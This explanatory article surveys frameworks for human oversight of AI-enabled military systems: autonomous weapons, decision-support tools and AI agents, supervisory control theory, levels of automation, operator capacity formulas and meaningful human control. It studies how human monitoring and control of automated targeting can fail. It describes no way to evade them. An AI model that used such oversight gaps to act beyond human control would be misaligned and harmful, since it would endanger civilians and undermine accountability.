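# Human oversight frameworks for AI-enabled military systems

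## What is being overseen, and by whom

Human oversight frameworks for AI-enabled military systems are the directives, legal positions, technical standards and working procedures through which governments, armed forces and researchers try to keep people in charge of machines that take part in the use of force. An AI-enabled military system is any military system in which AI informs, recommends or carries out an action. Examples include a drone that finds its own target, a program that suggests targets to an officer, and software that plans and runs a chain of tasks without step-by-step instructions. The best-known framework is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012. Humanitarian organisations, other governments and engineers have written others. The frameworks differ considerably, but most respond to the worry that a person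 can hold formal authority over an attack and still lack the time, information or means to use it.

### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy drone could already do this in the early 1990s. It detects, attacks and destroys enemy radar emitters without a person choosing the particular radar (Just Security, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026). The sensors on an autonomous weapon measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of object (International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). The person who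 launched it therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or exactly when and where. None of this requires AI, and the ICRC's definition also covers mines and some of the close-in defences that warships use against incoming missiles.

A decision-support system gathers information, proposes targets or recommends actions to a person who formally decides. The US military's main example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which was in use in every American regional command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares such software with autonomous weapons and finds that they differ mainly in how they lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant can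 strike at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it.

How much protection that person provides depends on what they can check. An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes an Australian commander who receives a strike recommendation at 02:47 from an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. An allied intelligence cell, whose members the commander has never met, spent sixteen hours building up the record of the target's habits and movements. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of them to give advice. The commander improvises a question to the allied cell, gets an answer and approves. The commander formally made the decision, but knew nothing about the target except what the ally's model and staff had supplied, and could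 not fully audit the recommendation. The essay does not identify a real strike, so the scenario illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. In the extreme case, where operators passively approve whatever appears on the screen, Blanchard and Bruun call the support system a "de facto" autonomous weapon.

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that interprets a goal, plans steps and uses tools to pursue it. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on governing military AI agents, adds that they work over long periods and coordinate with other agents. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, launched Agent Network. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders, "within seconds" according to the department. The department also says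 that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and leaves every decision to commanders (Defense One, 2026).

Even if that assurance holds, an agent changes the basis of the commander's decision. A conventional decision-support program processes data that people have chosen. An agent can also choose which sources to search, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats this as a transfer of decision rights, because that choice determines what information the commander has. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes how armed forces are bringing agents into intelligence analysis, battlefield management and data fusion (merging reports from many sources into one picture). Much of that work happens well before anyone releases a weapon.

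The same system can fall into different categories depending on its mode or the policy for its use. The US Patriot air defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages without the operator. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission while an operator only supervises, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Agents are harder to classify. Just Security finds no clear position for them in the Pentagon's definitions, while *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues that software which selects targets and directs weapons is itself a weapon system and belongs under the same directive as a drone. That would be a large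 change. The ICRC's position paper, for example, excludes decision-support tools from its definition of an autonomous weapon.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces choose and attack targets through a repeating process called the targeting cycle. Doctrines divide it differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions into four phases:

1. Commanders set the goals that the attacks should serve. AI has had little direct part here, although wargaming software may influence the goals indirectly.
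2. Staff identify targets, draw up target lists and choose the means of attack. Decision-support systems reportedly nominate targets at this stage, for instance by comparing one person's pattern of life with those of people already under suspicion. Developers also offer language models that help plan an attack or choose a munition, and some commentators expect AI to improve estimates of civilian damage.
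3. Forces carry out the mission: they locate the target, confirm it and attack. Autonomous weapons work only in this phase. Decision-support systems work here too. An Israeli system known as "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a person already on the target list reaches a given place.
4. Staff assess what the attack achieved and what it damaged. AI can help them compile damage assessments and after-action reports.

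The phases overlap and feed back into each other. Within them, forces follow a shorter sequence against a particular target: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. An attack therefore has no single moment of decision. A name that software put on a list in phase two may reach the operator in phase three as a settled target. An approval step only at the point of firing would come after most of the work that decision-support systems and agents now take part in.

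### What the law asks of attackers

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties on those who attack. Distinction requires them to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions make the first two duties possible by requiring attackers to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts change.

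These duties fall on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, and on the states they serve. The ICRC holds that nobody can delegate the legal judgement to a machine, because the rules assume that a person will assess the particular situation. Whether a fighter is trying to surrender, or whether destroying a bridge justifies the deaths of people living beside it, depends on context that a general target profile leaves out. Someone must also be accountable for the judgement afterwards, and software cannot owe reparations as a state can or stand trial as a commander can.

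This does not rule out help from machines. Blanchard and Bruun report broad acceptance that people may rely on automated tools when they apply the rules and that this reliance has limits, though the exact limits are in dispute. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC limited such reliance to tools that support human decisions without hindering or replacing them.

The type of system affects when the legal judgement takes place. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. With a decision-support system, the commander can judge a particular attack, but only using information that software has already filtered. In both cases, designers, data staff, commanders and operators all shape the result, so a mistake may be hard to trace to any one person, which lawyers call the problem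 of many hands.

Before fielding a new weapon, means or method of warfare, states party to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether they could lawfully use it (Article 36). This duty clearly covers autonomous weapons, but whether it covers decision-support software is unsettled. The ICRC argues that it does when the software forms part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons.

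### Control, oversight and the loop

Policy documents often use "control" and "oversight" as if they were the same thing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them by timing and level. Control is the ability to start, limit, change or stop what a system does, before or during operation. Oversight is watching, reviewing and correcting the work of a system and its users. It happens at the level of policy and management, or after the event, and the people who do it need not operate anything. For example, an abort button and a software limit that keeps a drone inside a ten-kilometre square are both controls, while an inquiry into what the drone hit is oversight.

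Oversight prevents harm only if the overseer notices a fault in time and has a working control to stop the system. Manheim and Homewood treat noticing the fault as the basic requirement of oversight. They classify a person who monitors a system live and can step in as an overseer who triggers a control. The boundary between oversight and control is not always clear, and they admit that a quality inspector on a production line could count as either, depending on how one defines the system's limits. They ask whoever deploys a system to state which arrangement applies, against which risk, and how it could fail.

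Military writers describe a person's role during operation in terms of a loop. With a person in the loop, the system cannot act until that person approves. A person on the loop watches and can stop an action the system has started itself. When people are out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. Engineers use finer scales, known as levels of automation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches the loop terms to the categories in Directive 3000.09: semi-autonomous weapons have a person in the loop, human-supervised autonomous weapons have one on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons leave people out of the loop. The match is loose in one respect, because the directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A person can therefore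 count as in the loop without having approved each tank as a target.

Being in the loop does not guarantee much influence either. Bode (2025) found in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that air defence operators who are formally in or on the loop often have only a couple of seconds to react and a limited understanding of what the system is doing. An April 2026 revision of American doctrine anticipates a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this describes present practice and does not contradict the forecast.

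### Who has a part to play

People who never see the battlefield do much of the oversight. Developers decide at the design stage what kinds of object a system will treat as a target. The procurement agency writes the requirements and decides whether to buy. Testers check whether the system behaves as its users expect. Directive 3000.09 requires them to test it in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary, and again if machine learning or anything else changes how it operates. Legal advisers review the weapon before adoption and later advise on attacks, sometimes under tight deadlines. A US memorandum of September 2026, for example, asks for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. For weapons that need senior review under the directive, two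 under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve formal development, and a similar panel must approve fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

During operations, the commander authorises the use of the system and sets its limits, and the operator runs or monitors it within them. The revised American doctrine keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. Investigators review operations afterwards. The Pentagon announced such an investigation in 2026, after a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children.

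The legislature is furthest from the weapon, but it controls funding and can demand answers. The US Congress requires notice of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, notice of waivers, and a yearly report until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) then wrote to the Pentagon to ask what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces. Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed ten Pentagon AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers that review.

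The frameworks that assign work to these people differ on three questions. The first is whether people can supervise machines that are too fast and too numerous for them to follow. The second is whether a person must decide on each attack, as many states have argued in United Nations talks, or need only set the limits within which a system attacks. The third is whether armed forces and ministries actually carry out the testing, training and review that the frameworks assume.

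## Supervisory control, the engineering approach the frameworks inherit

Engineers were studying the first of these questions, whether people can supervise fast and numerous machines, long before armed forces used AI to find targets. Their main answer was supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits, an automatic system acts, and the person monitors and intervenes. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed much of its theory from the 1960s onwards. Military frameworks inherited many of its terms and assumptions, and some problems engineers had already found in it.

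### Origins in remote manipulation

Supervisory control grew out of machines for handling materials too dangerous to touch. In the mid-1940s Raymond Goertz of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States developed paired mechanical arms for work with radioactive material. The operator stood outside a sealed chamber and moved one arm, and the other copied the movement inside. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the mechanical linkage, and television let the operator work from any distance, as Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*.

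A radio signal takes over two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth who steers an arm there sees each mistake only after making the next movement. The operator can move the arm a little, wait for the picture and move it again, but this is slow. In 1967 William Ferrell and Sheridan described an alternative in which the operator sends the distant machine a goal instead of a movement, and a computer there works towards it with its own sensors. Sheridan adds that this helps even without a delay when a machine must react faster than a distant person can, for example to avoid a collision; air defence crews also face this need for fast reactions.

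A program for a robot arm at MIT in the late 1970s shows how supervisory control divides work between an operator and a computer. The operator placed the gripper on a nut and recorded a short routine in which the arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If the arm measured more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again. Otherwise, the program returned control to the operator. The operator could stop the routine with a button, or take over by pulling on the control stick.

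### The supervisor's five tasks

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing (which he called teaching), monitoring, intervening and learning. In a hypothetical example, a crew operates a missile battery that protects an airfield, in airspace shared with friendly aircraft.

1. The crew plans. It decides which parts of the airfield matter most, how many interceptors to keep in reserve and how much risk to friendly aircraft it will accept.
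2. It instructs the system by turning the plan into settings. The battery may fire at objects that fly like ballistic missiles and are heading for the airfield. It may not fire at anything in the corridor that returning aircraft use.
3. It monitors the battery at work, compares the labels on the screen with flight plans and radio reports, and checks that the radar is working.
4. It intervenes when something looks wrong. It might cancel a launch against what could be a returning aircraft, or switch the battery from automatic to manual.
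5. It learns. After the shift the crew goes through the records, works out why the software mislabelled an aircraft and changes the settings or its own procedures.

Some versions of the list count diagnosing faults as a separate task, between monitoring and intervening. It might be the hardest task for this crew. An odd track could be a real missile, a radar fault or a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, and the crew has to find out which before it knows whether to cancel the launch. Planning and learning can take days, but the crew has to diagnose the track before a missile could arrive.

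*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes how American air defence had moved its operators into this role. At first, gun crews fired at whatever threatened them. Later, computers began to pool information for commanders, and one system, Missile Minder, recommended which unit should fire at which threat. Patriot, which arrived in the early 1980s, built this kind of logic into the weapon itself. Its operators managed a stock of weapons against a whole attack, whereas operators had previously engaged one threat after another.

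Hawley and colleagues regarded this as unavoidable because attacks had become too fast and complex for manual work. Patriot's automatic mode had succeeded against ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars, although misclassified tracks had led it to fire on friendly forces. But Hawley and colleagues also wrote that nobody understood well what the supervisor's job consisted of, how to support it or how to train people for it. They put most of the difficulties into two groups: operators lose situation awareness (their grasp of what is out there, what it means and what is likely to happen next), and their skills decay.

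### Levels and stages of automation

A crew that delegates must also decide how much to delegate. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation. The table condenses these levels and applies them to the missile battery.

| Level | What the computer does | In the missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does everything | The crew finds the target, aims and fires |
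| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | The screen lists the available interceptors or recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The battery fires after the operator presses a button |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in a limited time | The battery fires in ten seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or only if its own rules call for it | The operator learns of the launch afterwards, or may not |
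| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The battery fires and accepts no override |

Up to level 5 the person is in the loop, and at level 6 on the loop. If a distracted operator does nothing, the system doesn't launch at level 5 but does at level 6. From level 7 up, the operator can affect only later launches. Sheridan also distinguished sharing control, where person and computer handle different parts of a job at the same time, from trading it, where one hands the job to the other. As Hawley and colleagues note, an operator who switches Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic is trading control, and then has to judge when to take it back.

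A single number doesn't show which parts of the process the computer performs, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the process into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The missile battery might rate high on the first two, because the radar finds objects and the software labels them without human help. It might rate in the middle on the third, where it recommends an interceptor, and low on the fourth, where a person presses the button. If the software has labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, requiring a person to press the button gives little protection, because the recommendation is based on the wrong label. The Australian commander who had ninety seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally was in much the same position.

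Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to judge each level of automation first by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. It is uncertain how well these models predict behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the engineer David Kaber, agreed that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that researchers should turn from artificial tasks to the problems of real ones.

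### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Supervisory control lets one person look after several machines, because each needs attention only now and then. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used that name for the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. The usual formula derives it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to bring it back up. While one vehicle works alone, the person can attend to others, so the number of vehicles is

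N = 1 + NT/IT

If a drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds and each interaction takes 20 seconds, the operator can handle six other drones in that time, for a total of seven.

This works only if the drones need help one at a time, the operator responds at once, and the operator always turns to the right drone. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that none of this holds in practice. A second drone may need help while the operator is busy with the first, or the operator may fail to notice that a drone needs help at all. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT):

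N = 1 + NT/(IT + WT)

With a wait of 20 seconds, the answer falls from 7 to 1 + 120/(20 + 20) = 4.

Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits in an experiment with twelve people, nine of them serving officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences, with one of four kinds of software support. The most automated kind armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In the harder sessions, waiting lowered the estimated capacity by 36 per cent with the most automated kind and by up to 67 per cent with the others. Problems that the operator had not noticed accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

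Operators struggled most with software that predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each kind of software, and none had flown drones operationally, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell advise caution in applying them to other settings. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that more computer help always frees the operator's attention.

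Even with waiting time included, the formula gives an upper limit, not a prediction. It treats the vehicles as identical and independent, and its basic form assumes that a person can be busy all the time. Seven drones at 20 seconds each fill the entire 140-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, and five drones would already exceed that threshold. Waiting time also tends to grow with the number of vehicles, so a designer who measures it with four drones cannot assume the same figure for twelve.

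For military use, the formula's more serious omission is the quality of the operator's decisions. Nehme and Cummings observe that it does not measure how well the whole mission goes. An interaction counts as finished once the vehicle performs acceptably again, whether or not the operator understood what it was about to attack. N also rises with neglect time, from 7 to 61 if better software lets each drone fly alone for 1,200 seconds. The operator would then attend to each drone about once every twenty minutes and might know very little about what it was doing in between.

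### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves human supervisors the hardest task and takes away their practice at it. Her main examples came from process plants, where designers automated what they knew how to automate and left operators the rest, which was mostly watching the system and taking over when it failed.

A take-over usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But an expert who has spent months watching a screen may have become a beginner, because manual skills fade without use and people easily recall only the knowledge they use often. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Those who ran plants by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who has to take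 over in seconds must act on minimal information. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first supervisors were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would never acquire.

Monitoring is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge called monitoring an "impossible task" when the computer has the job because it decides faster and better than a person. The operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable, without the knowledge to do so reliably.

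She still recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are cheap and simple to shut down. If a process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can deal with the failure by hand, provided that regular hands-on work or simulator training maintains the skill. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. If people must check the computer's decisions in detail, it has to decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

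These remedies suit the missile battery badly, because shutting it down may let a missile through and slowing the software to a human pace would defeat its purpose. The remaining option is to train the operators. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. In a much later article that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits her with predicting problems that went on to cause accidents, and considers the ironies still unresolved.

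### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

Meanwhile, American military planners had turned the levels of automation into something Sheridan never intended, roadmaps in which each level was a milestone on the way to a more autonomous vehicle. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report to the Pentagon from its scientific advisers, called the practice "counter-productive" and recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy.

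The Board's first reason was that planners had misread the scale. Sheridan had offered it as a way to describe how a person and a machine are working together at a given moment. In the roadmaps, planners treated it as a ranking of machine intelligence and assumed that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission. But a drone performs many functions at once, each with its own division of labour. It may navigate alone while a person identifies the target, and the division may change between take-off, search and attack.

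The roadmaps also shifted money and attention from the joint work of machine and operator to the machine itself. Programmers neglected the displays and tools that operators and commanders use to confirm that a system is doing what they want. The resulting designs performed poorly in unexpected situations, and the services had to add staff to compensate. The Board said the levels encouraged commanders to think of people and computers as rivals, and blamed them for some of the fear of uncontrolled machines.

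Instead of using levels, the Board proposed that designers decide, for each system, which functions go to the computer and which to people at each rank, from the vehicle operator to the mission commander, and plan how that allocation changes during the mission. It also proposed that they make the trade-offs explicit, since software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may fail badly in unexpected ones.

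The criticism is convincing when levels are used as a roadmap, but less so when they describe one function at one moment. The four-stage version of 2000 had also already addressed part of it. Manheim and Homewood identify a remaining weakness, arguing that levels focus on who decides and who acts, while many failures begin earlier, when people try to make sense of the situation.

The Pentagon had asked the Board how to use autonomy "more aggressively", so its report is not an argument for restraint. Its assurance that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level" is little reassurance on its own, because the phrase also covers a commander who approved a mission in the morning and then lost contact with the drone.

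### Teaming as an alternative

The main engineering alternative to supervisory control is human-machine teaming, in which a person and a machine share tasks and adjust to each other as they work. The Board leaned toward teaming when it described every autonomous system as a joint human-machine system. Teaming is attractive as an answer to Bainbridge because a person who does part of the work stays in practice and knows the current situation. In the missile battery, the software might handle the clear cases and pass doubtful tracks to the operator, who would identify some aircraft on every shift.

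Shared work takes more of the operator's attention, though, so one person can handle fewer machines, and it may not improve the result. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with a computer's help because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer's as well. The people in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment who became absorbed in the schedule were also working closely with their software.

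### What military frameworks keep and what they add

Military frameworks keep the core of Sheridan's arrangement. A commander delegates within limits, an operator monitors, and somebody can intervene. Limits on where a weapon may go, how long it may operate and what it may attack are instructions in his sense. The human-supervised weapons in Directive 3000.09 resemble level 6.

The frameworks add legal duties to the engineering approach. An engineer can set an acceptable level of performance and check whether person and machine together reach it, but good average performance does not satisfy an attacker's duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Intervention also has a narrower role, because a plant operator can often return a process to a safe state, while an explosion cannot be undone. Military frameworks therefore have to put more weight on decisions before launch.

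The frameworks also add institutions. The same shift appears in civilian work such as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a framework for high-risk uses of AI. This framework still defines oversight by monitoring and intervention, but it requires organisations to assign oversight deliberately and usually to spread it over several layers. One layer corrects individual outputs in real time, another tracks performance over many cases and retrains or redesigns the system, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. Sheridan's fifth task, learning, then becomes a job for the whole organisation. A battery crew can report that the software mislabelled an aircraft, but usually only the developer can correct the software.

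The third addition is moral responsibility. Bainbridge described the monitor's job as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility demands. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for harm without the power to prevent it. Among the military frameworks, meaningful human control addresses this problem most directly, by requiring that the people who answer for a use of force have enough understanding of it and influence over it.

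## Meaningful human control

Supporters of meaningful human control want people to have more than a formal power to approve attacks. They often illustrate this with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, firing a weapon with each press. The weapon can't fire without the person's approval, so the arrangement reaches level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with the person in the loop. But the person doesn't know what the weapon will hit and has no basis for refusing to fire. Supporters conclude that the person is part of the firing mechanism and does not control it.

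The position keeps the basic division of work in supervisory control but rejects judging an arrangement by the person's place in the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, urges the US Department of Defense to drop the loop terms and ask how, and to what extent, people keep control over a process.

### From Article 36 to Horowitz and Scharre

The term comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision on legal reviews of weapons. British policy at the time pointed in two directions. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. A 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence, however, described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire on its own. The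 note considered this legal, provided that the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied that a promise of human control means little until the government says how much, because somebody sets some of the parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon. It proposed three minimum requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that place.
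- **Action.** An operator has to do something to start the attack. Failing to object is not enough.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its results.

Human control must also cover individual attacks. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, context and effects. It based this demand on its view of the law. It argued that proportionality requires a person's moral judgement because no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. This was a response to the doctrine note, which had treated proportionality as a problem that software might one day solve. Article 36 also argued that the law draws its force from people who could break it and choose not to.

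In November 2013, Article 36 applied the idea of meaningful human control to weapons already in service in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memorandum for diplomats in Geneva. A sensor-fused munition searches an area that a commander has chosen shortly before launch and attacks the first object that matches its target profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus might also match. The commander's control therefore depends on the profile, the size and position of the area, and how long the weapon works alone. If the area is small and fixed and the time is short, the commander can know what else is there and apply the law. Article 36 thus initially accepted that people can exercise control through limits they set before launch, but it feared that states would cite better sensors to justify ever larger areas and longer periods.

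Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, started from weapons that few people object to. As Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, point out, a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have seconds to decide. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may have had no part in choosing it. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming missiles without a button press for each one. Horowitz and Scharre held that people control all these weapons, and identified three components that the cases share:

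1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained the operators, so that control over its use is effective.

Horowitz and Scharre left accountability off the list because they thought it followed from informed decisions. The third component is new and makes developers and trainers responsible for part of the control. Horowitz and Scharre also loosened the requirement of action. Article 36 wanted an operator to initiate each attack, but they asked for a conscious decision "about the use of weapons", which can be the decision to switch on a ship's defences and watch them.

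They left open whether meaningful human control should be a new legal rule or only a principle for building weapons that people can use within the existing rules. The choice matters because, under a new rule, a weapon that complied with every existing law would still be illegal if nobody meaningfully controlled it.

### Tracking and tracing

These lists set out what armed forces should provide, but not why those things amount to control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a theory of why, drawn from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that for people to be responsible for their everyday actions, the mechanism behind those actions must respond to reasons and must be their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to act on it,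 so the mechanism does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that somebody else put there.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and the people around it as one extended decision mechanism, and adapt both conditions to it.

The first is tracking: the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. They spell this out with conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks whether children are present at a target if

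- in a situation where children were present, it would indicate that they were; and
- in a situation where no children were present, it would not indicate any.

A good record is not enough, because the conditionals also cover situations that have not happened. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but it had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of its training photographs of wolves. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Target recognition software could likewise pass its trials by detecting something other than the target. Software that works with probabilities can still satisfy the conditionals, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be.

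To meet this condition, the system must track the facts and also do what the reasons require. If the presence of children is a reason to call off the attack, the attack must stop. The reasons can belong to designers, commanders or legislators as well as the operator, so a weapon that blocks an operator's unlawful order could still be under human control. A weapon under human control could also serve bad ends, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider control necessary but not sufficient for a morally good system. People who disagree about which reasons are relevant will also disagree about whether a system tracks them.

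The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases where responsibility goes back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving. A pilot who defers to a collision-avoidance system in an emergency had a duty to check beforehand that the system would leave room to do the right thing. The pilot cannot inspect everything, so the designers have a duty to make that check possible.

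Two invented cases show how a system can meet one condition and fail the other. In the first, a missile battery protects an airfield. In thousands of varied automated trials, it fired at missiles and held fire for friendly and civilian aircraft, even those that were damaged or far off course. It tracks the reasons that matter to an air defence commander. But the engineers who understand its identification software wrote it for civilian air traffic control and don't know that a contractor has connected it to a weapon. The contractor and the crew know that the battery can kill and that people will blame them for a mistake, but they can't get the information they need to predict when the software might fail. Nobody is in a position to understand both the machine and the stakes, so the battery fails tracing. If a procurement officer could have obtained the information but neglected to, the battery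 would pass, and the officer would bear some responsibility.

The other case is a drone that attacks radar. Its designer and its commander know exactly what it does. For several hours it will attack any emitter of a certain signal in its area, and it cannot perceive what is nearby. Both accept that they will answer for the results, so the drone meets the tracing condition. The enemy then parks a mobile radar beside a hospital. The commander now has a strong reason to stop, but the drone cannot respond to that reason and attacks, so it fails the tracking condition.

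Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected autonomous weapons in general to fail tracking, because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to every morally relevant feature of their surroundings. But whether a system fails depends largely on what counts as part of it. Over open sea, far from any hospital, a system made up of the drone, a careful commander and strict limits might respond to every reason likely to arise.

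### Turning the idea into requirements

An engineer cannot test directly for responsiveness to moral reasons. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control*, a paper on the design of AI systems in general, therefore turned tracking and tracing into four properties:

1. The system has an explicit moral operating domain: its designers have stated in which morally charged situations it may work, and it stays within them.
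2. People and AI have suitable and compatible pictures of the task, the situation and each other's abilities.
3. Each person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who know that they are morally responsible.

The radar-hunting drone lacks the first property if nobody has ruled out using it in places where mobile radars can end up next to hospitals. The missile battery lacks the third, because its crew is blamed for what the software does without having the means to control it.

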